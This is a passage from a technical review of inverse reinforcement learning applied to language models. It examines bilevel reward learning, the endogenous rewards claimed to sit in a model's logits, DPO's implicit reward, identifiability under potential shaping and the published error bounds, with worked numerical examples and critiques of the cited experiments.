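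The result doesn't depend on Gaussians. Let R(ŷ) be the average of r(ŷ, y) over the recorded outputs, and let the model be any distribution at all. The inner optimum is then proportional to exp(R/λ), as derived earlier. It equals q only if

R(ŷ) = λ log q(ŷ) + constant.

So for a sufficiently flexible model, every solution to the outer problem is the log density of the data, rescaled and shifted. Such a reward ranks answers by how common they are, and it adds no information about which answers are good beyond what the density already contains.

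If the reward has to take a restricted form, there may be no reward that reproduces the maximum likelihood model. Suppose the reward is c if the sample exactly matches the recorded answer and 0 otherwise. With the 70/30 data, A earns 0.7c on average and B earns 0.3c, and the optimal policy is 70/30 when 0.4c = λ log(7/3), or c ≈ 2.12λ. With three answers at frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, matching the ratio of the first two requires c ≈ 2.3λ, but matching the ratio of the last two requires c ≈ 5.5λ, so no exact-match reward reproduces all three frequencies.

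If a reward's assumed form could have failed to fit the data, a good fit is evidence for that form, as it was for the 22 road features in the taxi study. The Gaussian case gives no such evidence. The log density of a Gaussian is negative squared distance, up to scaling and a constant, so assuming that the data are Gaussian is the same as assuming that the reward is negative squared distance.

### Finding the reward by gradient descent

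Outside the Gaussian case, there's usually no formula for the best reward. Improving a reward by gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in its parameters φ would alter the model that the inner level produces, and how that would alter the likelihood. Benechehab and colleagues compute these effects with implicit differentiation, which avoids backpropagating through the inner training run.

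When the inner level has converged, its gradient g(φ, θ) with respect to the model's parameters θ is zero. It must stay zero as φ changes, because θ moves to the new optimum. Differentiating this condition gives

(∂g/∂θ)(dθ/dφ) + ∂g/∂φ = 0,

a linear system that one solves for dθ/dφ. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the likelihood with respect to φ.

In the one-dimensional example, g is −u + λ/(2b), and the equation gives db/du = −2b²/λ. At u = 1, the variance b is 0.5 and its derivative with respect to u is −0.5. The derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to b is −7. Multiplying the two derivatives gives the negative log-likelihood a slope of 3.5 with respect to u, so the solver should lower u towards its best value, 1/8.

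For a neural network, ∂g/∂θ is a matrix of second derivatives with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Benechehab and colleagues solve the system with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure that avoids storing the whole matrix. The alternatives are to differentiate through every step of the inner training run, which takes a lot of memory, or to try many rewards without gradients, which becomes impractical when the reward has many parameters. However, the equation used in implicit differentiation holds only if the inner training has reached an optimum.

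The experiment on synthetic Gaussian data started u at 1 and ran 100 outer steps of 50 inner steps each. The solver brought u close to its theoretical value, even though the model was a neural network rather than the linear model used in the proof. This confirms that the solver works, at least when it has one number to find.

On the synthetic data, policy gradient training with the theoretically optimal reward followed almost the same likelihood curve as ordinary likelihood training, and it matched the mean and variance of the data sooner. The speed comparison was uneven, because the optimal reward contained the true noise level, which ordinary likelihood training had to learn. With plain squared distance as the reward, the model's variance sometimes shrank to zero and the negative log-likelihood diverged.

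### Classification and robot dynamics

Σ is unknown for real data, so Benechehab and colleagues tried two substitutes. One uses the solver. The other is a heuristic that plugs the overall covariance of the outputs into the formula in place of the covariance given the input. These can differ greatly. If y is 3x plus noise with variance 4, and x is uniform between −5 and 5, the overall variance of y is 79, so the heuristic would set u about twenty times too low.

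The heuristic was tested on two classification datasets, using logistic regression models. The reward was the distance between the true label and a label sampled from the model, with each label coded as a vector containing a single one and zeros elsewhere. The right-hand column shows the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

| Dataset | Likelihood | Squared distance | Heuristic | Most common class |
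|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | 79.8% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 77.9% |
| Poker | 48.6% | 38.2% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

The task in Credit default is to predict which credit card clients will miss a payment. According to OpenML, a public repository of datasets, 23,364 of the 30,000 clients are in the majority class, so always predicting that class would be right about 78% of the time. The heuristic beats this baseline by about four points, and likelihood training beats it by about two. The area under the ROC curve is less sensitive to the imbalance. It measures the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. On this measure the heuristic and likelihood training are closer, at 71.3% and 70.5%.

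The Poker result is weaker. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Poker Hand* page lists ten classes, from nothing to a royal flush, and about half of the hands contain nothing. The likelihood model did worse than a program that always answers "nothing", which suggests a poorly trained baseline or a model unsuited to the task. A linear function of suits and ranks has little chance of detecting a pair. A score four points above the likelihood model's is about two points better than always answering "nothing".

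Neither comparison tests the theory directly. Class labels are not Gaussian, so the formula for U* is not guaranteed to be optimal for them. The results for these datasets are also given as accuracies and areas under the curve, although the outer level is supposed to maximise likelihood.

The other experiment does report likelihood. The task was to predict the next state of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from its current state and action. The data came from three policies, labelled simple, medium and expert. Lower is better on both measures.

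| Method | Squared error: simple, medium, expert | Negative log-likelihood: simple, medium, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 4.25, 4.59, 5.39 | 0.47, 0.73, 0.49 |
| Squared distance | 1.99, 2.41, 1.74 | 5.28, 7.96, 4.20 |
| Heuristic | 2.30, 2.74, 1.98 | 2.67, 2.86, 2.90 |
| Solver | 1.90, 2.31, 1.76 | 2.08, 2.32, 2.08 |

The solver's reward cuts the squared error by more than half compared with likelihood training. Plain squared distance already achieves almost all of that gain, so little of it comes from the choice of reward. The squared-distance rewards probably do better because they weight all errors equally, while a Gaussian likelihood divides each squared error by the model's predicted variance and so penalises large errors less where that variance is high.

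Ordinary likelihood training achieves a much higher likelihood than optimising the selected reward, even though the outer level selects that reward to maximise likelihood. It should do at least as well, for the reason given at the start. The gap is probably this large because the reward is restricted. The variance that optimises the reward is (λ/2)U⁻¹, which is the same for every input because U is. Likelihood training lets the network predict a different variance for different states.

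Benechehab and colleagues did not test a language model, and they list fine-tuning one as future work. It isn't obvious how the method would apply to one, since squared distance between two sentences has no standard meaning.

### Learning a separate reward model

Benechehab and colleagues say the closest earlier work is *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* by Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022). That paper uses the same two levels, but its reward model scores a state and an action without comparing them with anything, so it can score behaviour that appears nowhere in the data.

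Their method depends on a simple gradient. For a single decision with λ = 1, the inner optimum satisfies log p(y) = r(y) − log Z, and the gradient of log Z is the average of ∇r(y) over the policy's own samples. The gradient of the likelihood is therefore

(average of ∇r over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇r over the policy's samples).

Training raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the policy's answers until the two effects cancel on average. If each answer's reward can be adjusted separately, the gradient for r(y) is q(y) − p(y), which is also the gradient SFT applies to the model's logits. The methods differ only when the reward model has to generalise from one answer to another, or when the policy fails to reach the inner optimum.

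Solving the inner problem again after each change to the reward would be slow, so Zeng and colleagues alternate one policy step with one reward step. They prove that the average squared gradient shrinks as 1/√K over K iterations. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the problem is the dual of maximum entropy IRL and has no local optima, so the method finds the best weights.

They tested it on simulated robots, using a single expert trajectory. On the Hopper task, behaviour cloning scored 20 and their method about 3,100, against 3,593 for the expert. On Humanoid, cloning scored 78 and the state-only version of their method 5,390, slightly above the expert's 5,351. They then learned a reward from one simulated ant and used it to train another with different dynamics. The second ant scored 188, compared with 320 for training on the true reward and 156 for the best rival method. A density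 over the first ant's actions can't transfer in this way, which is the best argument for recovering a reward at all.

These experiments gave the learner a simulator as well as demonstrations. By practising, it learned what happens after a mistake, and one good trajectory contains almost no information about that. A language model gains less from this kind of practice because the effect of adding a token to a text is already known. It can sample its own answers, but it can learn how good they are only from the reward model.

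### From robots to language models

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), Li, Zeng and colleagues applied the two-level problem to language models, replacing the entropy bonus with RLHF's KL penalty. With a reference model p₀ and a penalty weight β, the inner optimum is p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Its log-likelihood on the data is the average of r/β + log p₀, minus log Z. Log Z is the maximum, over all policies, of the expected r/β minus the KL divergence from p₀. Substituting this gives a minimax problem in which the reward model is trained to widen the reward gap between demonstrations and the policy's samples, and the policy is trained to narrow it. Training can alternate between the two without computing second derivatives.

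To show how the result differs from SFT, Li and colleagues take three answers, a reference model that gives each a probability of one third, and a dataset that contains only the third answer. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, the two-level method gives the third answer a probability of exp(R/β)/(2 + exp(R/β)). When R = 2β, this is about 79%, which leaves about 11% for each of the others. They present this as an advantage, since there may be good reasons why the pretrained model gave the other answers some probability.

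The advantage comes from the limit R on the reward. As R grows, the solution approaches the SFT solution. A two-level method that fully maximises likelihood therefore returns the maximum likelihood model, and can improve on it only by falling short of the maximum in some useful way.

Li and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one with an explicit reward model and one without. The explicit version used a 1-billion-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, trained on a preference dataset with the rejected answers removed. On test pairs, SFT gave a higher probability to the rejected answers than to the preferred ones, while their methods did the opposite. The policy also beat SFT according to a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, but they had used that model to select the 10,000 best training answers. The learner saw no comparisons, but human preferences had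 shaped its data twice, through the choice of preferred answers and through this selection.

The other version computes the reward from the policy itself, as β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It includes SPIN, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers, as a special case. On Zephyr-7B, an already fine-tuned model, it raised the average over six benchmarks from 59.48% to 61.03%. SPIN reached 61.02%, so the more general method improved on it by only 0.01 percentage points. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 37.27% to 37.69%.

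### Demonstrations as winners

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep the reward model separate and train it on pairs of answers, as RLHF does. They label each demonstration as the winner and the current policy's answer to the same prompt as the loser. They then optimise the policy against the reward model, sample new losers from it and repeat.

One can work out what such a reward model learns. If demonstrations follow q and the model's answers follow p, the pairwise loss is lowest when

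r(y) = log(q(y)/p(y)) + constant.

The reward measures how much more common an answer is among the demonstrations than in the model's output. Suppose the writers choose A 70% of the time and the current model chooses it 90% of the time. The reward is then about −0.25 for A and 1.10 for B, although the writers preferred A. The reward describes a correction to the current model, so a reward model learned against a different model would give different scores. Optimising this reward exactly, with a KL penalty of weight 1 relative to the current model, multiplies the current model's distribution p by q/p, which gives q, the maximum likelihood solution.

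In practice neither step is exact, but the results are good. For summarisation, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. According to GPT-4o, the small model's summaries beat the larger model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% after their method. The reward model's agreement with human comparisons also rose with each round. But the larger model had been through RLHF, so its summaries already reflected many human preference judgements. The experiment shows that a learner can extract some of that information from demonstrations, but not that preference data was unnecessary.

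For dialogue, they started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations:

| | SFT start | SPIN, round 2 | Their method, round 1 | Their method, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: average of six benchmarks | 60.03% | 59.84% | 61.73% | 62.76% |
| Policy: MT-Bench score | 5.37 | 3.29 | 6.33 | 6.60 |
| Reward model: RewardBench average | 55.91% | 38.89% | 68.45% | 69.78% |
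| Reward model: chat | 37.29% | 22.35% | 83.38% | 79.61% |
| Reward model: difficult chat | 50.11% | 52.08% | 58.55% | 62.72% |
| Reward model: reasoning | 74.08% | 29.09% | 81.70% | 87.88% |
| Reward model: safety | 62.15% | 52.04% | 50.16% | 48.92% |

MT-Bench scores answers in two-turn conversations, and RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The learned reward model improved on every category except safety, where it fell to chance level. This may be because, under the formula above, the reward model can only learn about differences between the demonstrations and the language model's own answers. If both contain few refusals of harmful requests, or handle such requests alike, it learns nothing about safety from comparing them and may judge safety by features it learned elsewhere, such as detail or fluency. That would be a serious gap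 in a reward intended for alignment, because the average score does not show it.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Later work learns a reward for the individual steps of a solution. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes R-AIRL, which trains a reward model to distinguish expert reasoning from the policy's own. R-AIRL then uses the same reward to train the policy, choose among its answers and locate errors, without step-by-step labels or an external answer checker.

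Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, use worked solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems. The likelihood gradient calls for samples from the optimal policy under the current reward, which nobody has. They sample from the current policy instead and weight each solution by exp(r(y))/p(y), the importance sampling correction from the previous section. They report the following average accuracies, where the outcome reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise:

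| | Qwen2.5-3B: maths, coding | Qwen3-4B: maths, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.4%, 22.5% | 30.5%, 34.0% |
| Behaviour cloning on Claude's solutions | 20.6%, 21.4% | 25.7%, 31.5% |
| Outcome reward | 31.7%, 24.1% | 38.4%, 35.5% |
| Cloning, then outcome reward | 25.7%, 21.6% | 34.7%, 35.3% |
| rePIRL | 33.5%, 27.7% | 41.6%, 39.8% |

Cloning made both models worse on average, so Claude's solutions were more useful for learning a reward than for direct imitation. But rePIRL's results also depend on checking whether the policy's solutions are correct. The policy's reward in these runs is mostly the outcome reward, with the learned reward added at a weight of 0.05 or 0.1. The reward model's training also uses correctness, since it treats the policy's correct solutions as further expert examples and lowers the reward only for its failures. When Wu and colleagues dropped the extra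 expert examples, the smaller model's mathematics average fell from 33.5% to 31.7%, the same as with the outcome reward alone.

The lead is also smaller under a less noisy test. AIME 2024, one of the five mathematics benchmarks, has only 30 problems, and the main results use a single answer to each. When scores were averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, the smaller model scored 30.8% with rePIRL and 30.1% with the outcome reward, and the larger model scored 38.5% with rePIRL and 37.3% with the outcome reward.

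In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the policy without the outcome reward, though they do not describe removing the correctness labels from the reward model's training. The smaller model improved by 13.6 points to 59.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 52.0% for behaviour cloning on the same solutions and 63.6% for training on the outcome reward.

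## Do a language model's logits already contain a reward function?

The methods in the previous section all needed extra training to produce a reward. Li and colleagues argue that this training is unnecessary because a language model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, already contain a reward, which they call the endogenous reward. *Beyond Imitation* makes a similar claim about models that have been through SFT. Both papers derive the reward from inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method that Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) developed in *IQ-Learn* for simulated robots and video games.

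### Scoring a token by its future

A reward scores a single action, while a Q-function scores an action together with everything that can follow it. The "soft" version goes with entropy regularisation. Q(s, a) is the reward for adding token a to text s, plus the largest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy could collect afterwards. Let α be the weight of the entropy bonus, the λ of earlier formulas. The value of a text is

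V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where the sum runs over all tokens, and the optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

If there are only two possible tokens, with Q-values of 2 and 1, and α = 1, then V is log(e² + e) ≈ 2.31, and the policy picks the first token 73% of the time and the second 27%. The policy formula is the softmax, which language models use to turn logits into probabilities, so logits have the right form to be Q-values.

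Adding token a to text s always produces the same longer text s′, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). Rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).

Garg and colleagues prove that rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one to one, which lets them search for a Q-function alone instead of a reward and a policy together. Trained on a single demonstration, their simulated humanoid scored 5,227, compared with the expert's 5,313. On the Hopper task, the recovered reward had a 0.99 correlation with the true reward.

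### How the objective becomes the SFT loss

For a prompt s₁ and a demonstration of H tokens, maximum entropy IRL maximises

Σ r(sₕ, aₕ) − V(s₁),

where V(s₁) is what the best policy would collect, including its entropy bonus. Replacing each reward with Q(s, a) − V(s′) gives

Σ [Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁)] − V(s₁).

This expression subtracts the value of every text from the bare prompt to the finished answer. The finished answer has a value of zero because nothing follows it, so the expression equals

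Σ [Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ)] = α Σ log π(aₕ|sₕ).

This is α times the log-likelihood of the demonstration. A model that maximises likelihood therefore also maximises the IRL objective, with its logits as the Q-function. If future rewards are discounted, the same steps lead to a likelihood that weights later tokens less.

The algebra is correct, but the result is less surprising than it looks, because fitting the reward here is the same as fitting the probabilities. Maximum entropy IRL already fits its reward by maximising likelihood, and in this case, unlike in the taxi study, the reward can take any value for any token after any text.

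*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) states that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights. Training changes which reward the logits correspond to.

### Which token gets the reward?

Since Q(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s), the endogenous reward is

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

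Likelihood training does not determine the V terms. Adding 3 to every logit after a given text leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises V for that text by 3. Suppose a model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, α is 1, and V is zero throughout. The token rewards are then −0.51 and −0.69. If we add 3 to every logit for the second token's position, the rewards become −3.51 and 2.31. The total is still −1.20, but the first token now looks far worse than the second.

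This is an example of potential shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to the reward at each step and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For any given answer, shaping can divide the total reward among the tokens in any way, including giving all of it to the last one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that all these versions also imply the same preferences between complete answers to a prompt, so human comparisons of whole answers couldn't show which version is right either.

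*Beyond Imitation* describes SFT as learning a dense reward, one that scores every token. Its particular reward comes from dropping V and scoring each token by log π. This choice is reasonable, but the demonstrations do not imply it. The original method of Garg and colleagues adds a penalty on the reward, which can select one reward from the many equivalent ones. The proof that SFT is a special case of that method omits the penalty.

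The same paper gives a theorem that bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy. The theorem requires a strongly convex penalty, but the equivalence with SFT was derived without one. The proof also assumes that the policy matches the expert exactly at the solution, and concludes that the penalty's gradient is zero there. But a strongly convex penalty has zero gradient only at the reward it penalises least, which does not depend on the demonstrations. With a squared penalty, that reward is zero for every token. The theorem therefore does not bound the error in a reward recovered from an SFT model.

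### A ranking by likelihood

Adding up the endogenous reward over a complete answer y to a prompt x cancels all the V terms except the first:

total reward = α log π(y|x) + V(x).

V(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks those answers by how likely the model is to write them. Li and colleagues also note that answers that occur often in the training data get a higher reward. The endogenous reward is the log-frequency reward from the 70/30 example, with the model's probabilities in place of the data's.

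Likelihood can differ from quality even when the model usually answers correctly. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 80% of the time, spread evenly over ten wordings, and an incorrect answer 20% of the time, always in the same words. Each correct wording has a probability of 8%, so the incorrect answer gets the highest reward.

Length has a similar effect. A ten-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a log-probability of −2.2, while a hundred-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has a log-probability of −5.1. The short answer scores higher even though each of its tokens is less probable. *Beyond Imitation* proves that if the marker that ends an answer is always at least as probable as any other token, the best policy under this reward stops immediately.

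Li and colleagues do not use the exact total in their experiments. In most of them, they multiply each token's reward by 0.95 for every token before it, so the hundredth token counts for only 0.6% as much as the first. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, and the score depends on shifts in the logits that likelihood training does not determine. The score therefore differs from the derived quantity, however well it performs.

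They also argue that their formula covers a common way of using a model as a judge. The judge sees a question and an answer, then a prompt asking whether the answer is correct, and the score is the log-probability of "Yes". This measures the likelihood of a verdict instead of the answer, which avoids the problems with wording and length. But V(x) cancels only between texts that follow the same prompt. Here each answer is part of the prompt, so V differs too, and the formula doesn't justify comparing the "Yes" probabilities of different answers.

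### The reward in Direct Preference Optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that also gives a language model an implicit reward, but derives it from human comparisons. It starts from the earlier formula for RLHF's optimal policy, π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where π_ref is the reference model. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

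Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the preference loss subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. Developers can therefore use β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score and train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

For answers of equal length, the endogenous reward is this formula with a uniform reference model. The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. Suppose DPO changes a model from 80% A and 20% B to 60% A and 40% B. With β = 1, the DPO reward is −0.29 for A and 0.69 for B, so B ranks first. The endogenous reward of the same trained model is −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B, plus a constant, so A ranks first. The DPO reward measures how training on people's choices changed the model's probabilities, while the endogenous reward also includes the probabilities the model assigned before that training.

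The DPO ratio splits into a sum over tokens, so each token gets a score. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management, and looked at the token scores. The altered words stood out. They also found that searching for high-probability answers, which in their theory means searching for high reward, raised the model's win rate by 10–15% when the search kept five candidates at a time. Wider searches gave much longer answers and lower win rates, which suggests that the implicit reward is unreliable when optimised too hard.

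*Beyond Imitation* borrows the ratio to remove the bias towards short answers. It scores each token by

log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s),

where π_ref is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. In a worked wage calculation, this score was low for the "2" that turned a correct 1.2 into an incorrect 2.2. Like the job offer, this is a hand-picked example.

The subtraction also changes what the reward measures. The score is the difference between the implicit rewards of two models, so it measures what the second half of training made more probable, and in general it is not a shaped version of either reward. Suppose the data contain 70% A, the halfway model gives A 60%, and the finished model matches the data. Optimising the score with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the finished model gives A 78%, more than its share of the data, because it extends the change from 60% to 70%. The paper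 uses a penalty weight of 0.00001, at which the exact optimum would give A almost all the probability. Any benefit must come from extending a useful change and ending the optimisation before it goes too far.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT learns an implicit reward of the same form as DPO's. They start from the problem of matching the demonstrators' behaviour with a KL penalty towards the base model, where a reward appears as an auxiliary function. When they measure the mismatch by total variation distance and replace the reward with DPO's formula for it, they get the SFT objective plus terms they treat as constant. But in Garg and colleagues' analysis, total variation corresponds to rewards within a fixed range, and the substitution ignores this limit.

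SFT and DPO do search among policies that are optimal for some reward, but this excludes very little, because every policy that gives each answer a non-zero probability is optimal for the reward defined by its own log-ratio to the reference model. When SFT starts, the model equals its reference, so this reward is zero for every answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether logits estimate the value of a text. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on four parts of a dataset and computed V from the logits after each step of worked mathematics solutions. The four models ranked the steps almost identically, and their rankings correlated positively with those of two other models. But the four models started from the same pretrained weights, so they could have inherited the same arbitrary shifts in their logits. Wang and colleagues also did not check whether steps with a high V were more likely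 to lead to a correct answer.

In their derivation, the KL term disappears from the SFT gradient, so they lowered the learning rate to keep the model closer to its starting point. With this change, a Mistral-7B model's length-adjusted win rate after DPO rose from 15.6% to 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The result is useful, but a lower learning rate could help for reasons unrelated to rewards.

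### Earlier work on likelihood and IRL

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) linked SFT to IRL before the papers on endogenous rewards appeared. It treats SFT's forward KL objective as a way of matching the demonstrators' distribution over whole answers. Matching the distribution over partial answers instead gives early tokens more weight, because every later partial answer contains them. Sun concluded that SFT suits tasks with a narrow range of acceptable answers. For open-ended tasks, Sun proposed adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell the model's answers from the demonstrations. The paper has no experiments and extracts no reward, and Sun argues that alignment should focus on producing good answers rather than on recovering the exact reward behind the demonstrations.

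Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the penalty that the equivalence with SFT omits. In units where α = 1, their loss for each token of a demonstration is

−log π(a|s) + c × (log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′))².

Here c is the weight of the penalty and γ is a discount on future reward. The squared part is called a temporal-difference term because it compares the values of successive texts. Apart from the discount, the expression inside the brackets is the endogenous reward, so the loss is ordinary likelihood training plus a penalty on large rewards. Setting c to zero gives SFT. When c is above zero, training affects V as well as the probabilities.

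The penalty improved performance on mathematics, summarisation and translation, mostly by small amounts, and produced more varied answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues then checked whether an answer's total reward predicted its task score. The correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04 for plain likelihood training, and between 0.17 and 0.65 for a version with the penalty that also trained on some of the model's own answers.

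This is direct evidence, but not conclusive, that ordinary likelihood training need not leave a useful reward in the logits. The correlations cover whole validation sets, so they compare answers to different prompts. The total reward includes V(x), which ordinary likelihood training leaves arbitrary, and random differences in V(x) between prompts could hide a real correlation among answers to the same prompt.

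### What the error bounds guarantee

Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the endogenous reward can misjudge preferences. They assume that a true reward exists and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference in reward, as in RLHF. For any two answers of H tokens, the preference probability implied by the endogenous reward differs from the true one by at most

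αHε/2.

Here ε is the largest gap between the log-probabilities that the demonstrators and the model give to any token after any text. *Beyond Imitation* shows that if training raises the total recovered reward by m, the true reward rises by at least m − 2Hε, where ε is now the largest error in the reward of any token. The paper calls this safe improvement, but the bound guarantees an improvement only if m exceeds 2Hε.

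For answers of 500 tokens and α = 1, the bounds come to:

| Largest error ε for any token | Bound on preference error | Gain needed for safe improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.004 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.69 | 173 | 693 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the preference bound gives no information once ε reaches 0.004. An ε of 0.01 means the model gets every token's probability right to within about 1%, even for tokens that almost never occur. If demonstrators use a token once in a million times and the model assigns it a probability of two in a million, ε is at least 0.69.

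The bound is loose because it assumes that every token has the largest possible error and all the errors push the comparison the same way. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, errors of 0.01 on each of the 1,000 tokens in two answers would typically add up to about 0.3, which changes a preference probability by at most 0.08. The endogenous reward could therefore be much more accurate than the theorem guarantees, but nobody has shown that real errors behave this way. Choosing a smaller α does not help, because it shrinks the differences in reward by the same factor as the bound and moves all the preferences towards 50/50.

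The safe-improvement bound is no easier to satisfy when the recovered reward is the log-ratio. A gain of 10 then means that π_SFT/π_ref for a typical answer grows about 22,000-fold. Subtracting log π_ref weakens the bound further. Even if log π_SFT were exactly the true reward, the subtraction would introduce an error equal to the magnitude of log π_ref. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, π_ref always gives at least one token a probability of 1/128,000 or less, so ε is at least 11.8. The theorem would therefore guarantee an improvement only if the gain exceeded 11,700.

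The guarantee about preferences also depends on a larger assumption, that the demonstrations come from an agent that is noisily optimal for a single reward. This is the assumption behind maximum entropy IRL. Li and colleagues state it, and their theorem on how errors accumulate over long answers relies on it too. Under this assumption, the demonstrators' log-probabilities are their preferences, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The guarantee then adds only that a model with nearly the same log-probabilities has nearly the same preferences.

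With α = 1, the assumption also means that the odds of people preferring one answer to another match the odds of their writing it rather than the other. If they write A 70% of the time and B 30%, they must choose A in 70% of direct comparisons. If they usually prefer B, a model that reproduced their writing perfectly would have an ε of zero but still rank the two answers in the wrong order.

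## How much about the writers' real goals can their text reveal?

The guarantees for the endogenous reward assume that a single, noisily optimal agent wrote the demonstrations and that the model's probabilities are almost exactly right. But even if a model reproduced the writers' probabilities perfectly, we might learn little from it about what they wanted, because different goals can produce identical text.

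### Rewards that fit any behaviour

In its original form, IRL can't exclude even a constant reward, under which every action is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposes choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives. This breaks the tie and gives a usable answer, but the demonstrator may not have cared as much about the difference as that reward implies. Cao and colleagues point out that if a driver always stops at red lights, any positive reward for stopping and zero for other actions will explain it, whether the reward is 1 or 1,000.

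Entropy regularisation rules out the constant reward, since an agent with no preferences would give every answer equally often. It also lets us infer the strength of a preference from how often writers choose each answer. If they choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, the reward for A must be higher by 0.85λ. But we can't infer λ from the text. A writer with a reward gap of 0.85 and a λ of 1 behaves exactly like a writer with a gap of 8.5 and a λ of 10, who cares more but is noisier. Cao and colleagues assume λ is known.

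### One free number for every text

Even when λ is known, the reward is not unique. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, for example, there are 128,000 unknown rewards after each text. The token probabilities must sum to one, so only 127,999 of them are independent, which leaves one free number for each text.

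*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions and to tasks of fixed length. Two rewards lead to the same probabilities only if they differ by potential shaping, which here adds ψ(s) − ψ(s′) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The function ψ can be any function that is zero once the task is over.

Texts form a tree in which every answer starts from the prompt and each token leads to a new branch. When the rewards along an answer to prompt x are summed, the ψ terms cancel, as the V terms did for the endogenous reward, leaving only ψ(x), which is the same for every answer. Shaping therefore changes neither the ranking of the answers nor the gaps between their total rewards. So if the writers are noisily optimal for one reward, their text determines how they rank answers to the same prompt.

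The text still doesn't determine the reward for each single token, and shaping can even reverse the order of two possible next tokens. Suppose reviewers continue "The film was" with "good" 70% of the time and "bad" 30%, and λ = 1. Scoring each token by its log-probability gives −0.36 for "good" and −1.20 for "bad". If ψ is −2 for the text "The film was bad" and zero for all other texts, the reward for "bad" rises to 0.80, and whichever token comes next loses 2. The reviewers' probabilities stay the same, but "bad" now has a higher reward than "good". In a maze, if two doors out of a room lead to the same place, shaping changes both rewards equally, so the difference between them is fixed. This comparison isn't possible in text, because two different next tokens never produce the same text.

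Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the log-probability a "myopic" reward. Under it, every text has a value of zero, so a writer never gains by looking ahead. This poorly describes someone telling a joke, who accepts a dull set-up for the sake of the punchline. The reward still gives complete jokes the right total, up to the constant for the prompt.

That constant makes comparisons across prompts meaningless. Suppose the most common answer to a medical question has a probability of 5% and the most common reply to a request for a joke has a probability of 0.1%. Their log-probabilities are −3.0 and −6.9, but adding 10 to ψ for the joke prompt reverses the order of their rewards without changing any probability. Treating prompt and answer as one document with nothing before it avoids the problem, because all documents then share a starting point. However, the reward then ranks documents by how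 often people write them, so a common question outranks a rare one. To read this ranking as a preference, we would have to assume that people choose their topics by the same noisy maximisation as their words.

### Does the softmax remove the ambiguity?

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) claim in *LC-ERD* that language models avoid this problem. Their method trains a model on the endogenous reward, adjusted by how closely the model agrees with a consensus of its own correct solutions. They accept that rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by a potential, but argue that a language model must normalise its probabilities over the vocabulary at every step, and that this fixes the potential and "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity". They conclude that the recovered reward is the unique one with the smallest norm, a measure of overall size.

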